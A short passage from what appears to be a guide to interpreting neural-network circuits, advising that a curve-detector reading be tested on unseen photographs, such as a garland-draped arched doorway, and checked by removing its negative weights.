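5. Test outside the original data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Someone who developed the reading on drawn curves should therefore test it on photographs without adjusting it, and include some where the inhibition ought to cause a mistake. For example, a garland that hangs in small loops along an arched doorway puts cups along the line of the arch. The detector should respond less to this doorway than to a bare one, and removing the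 negative weights should eliminate most of the difference.
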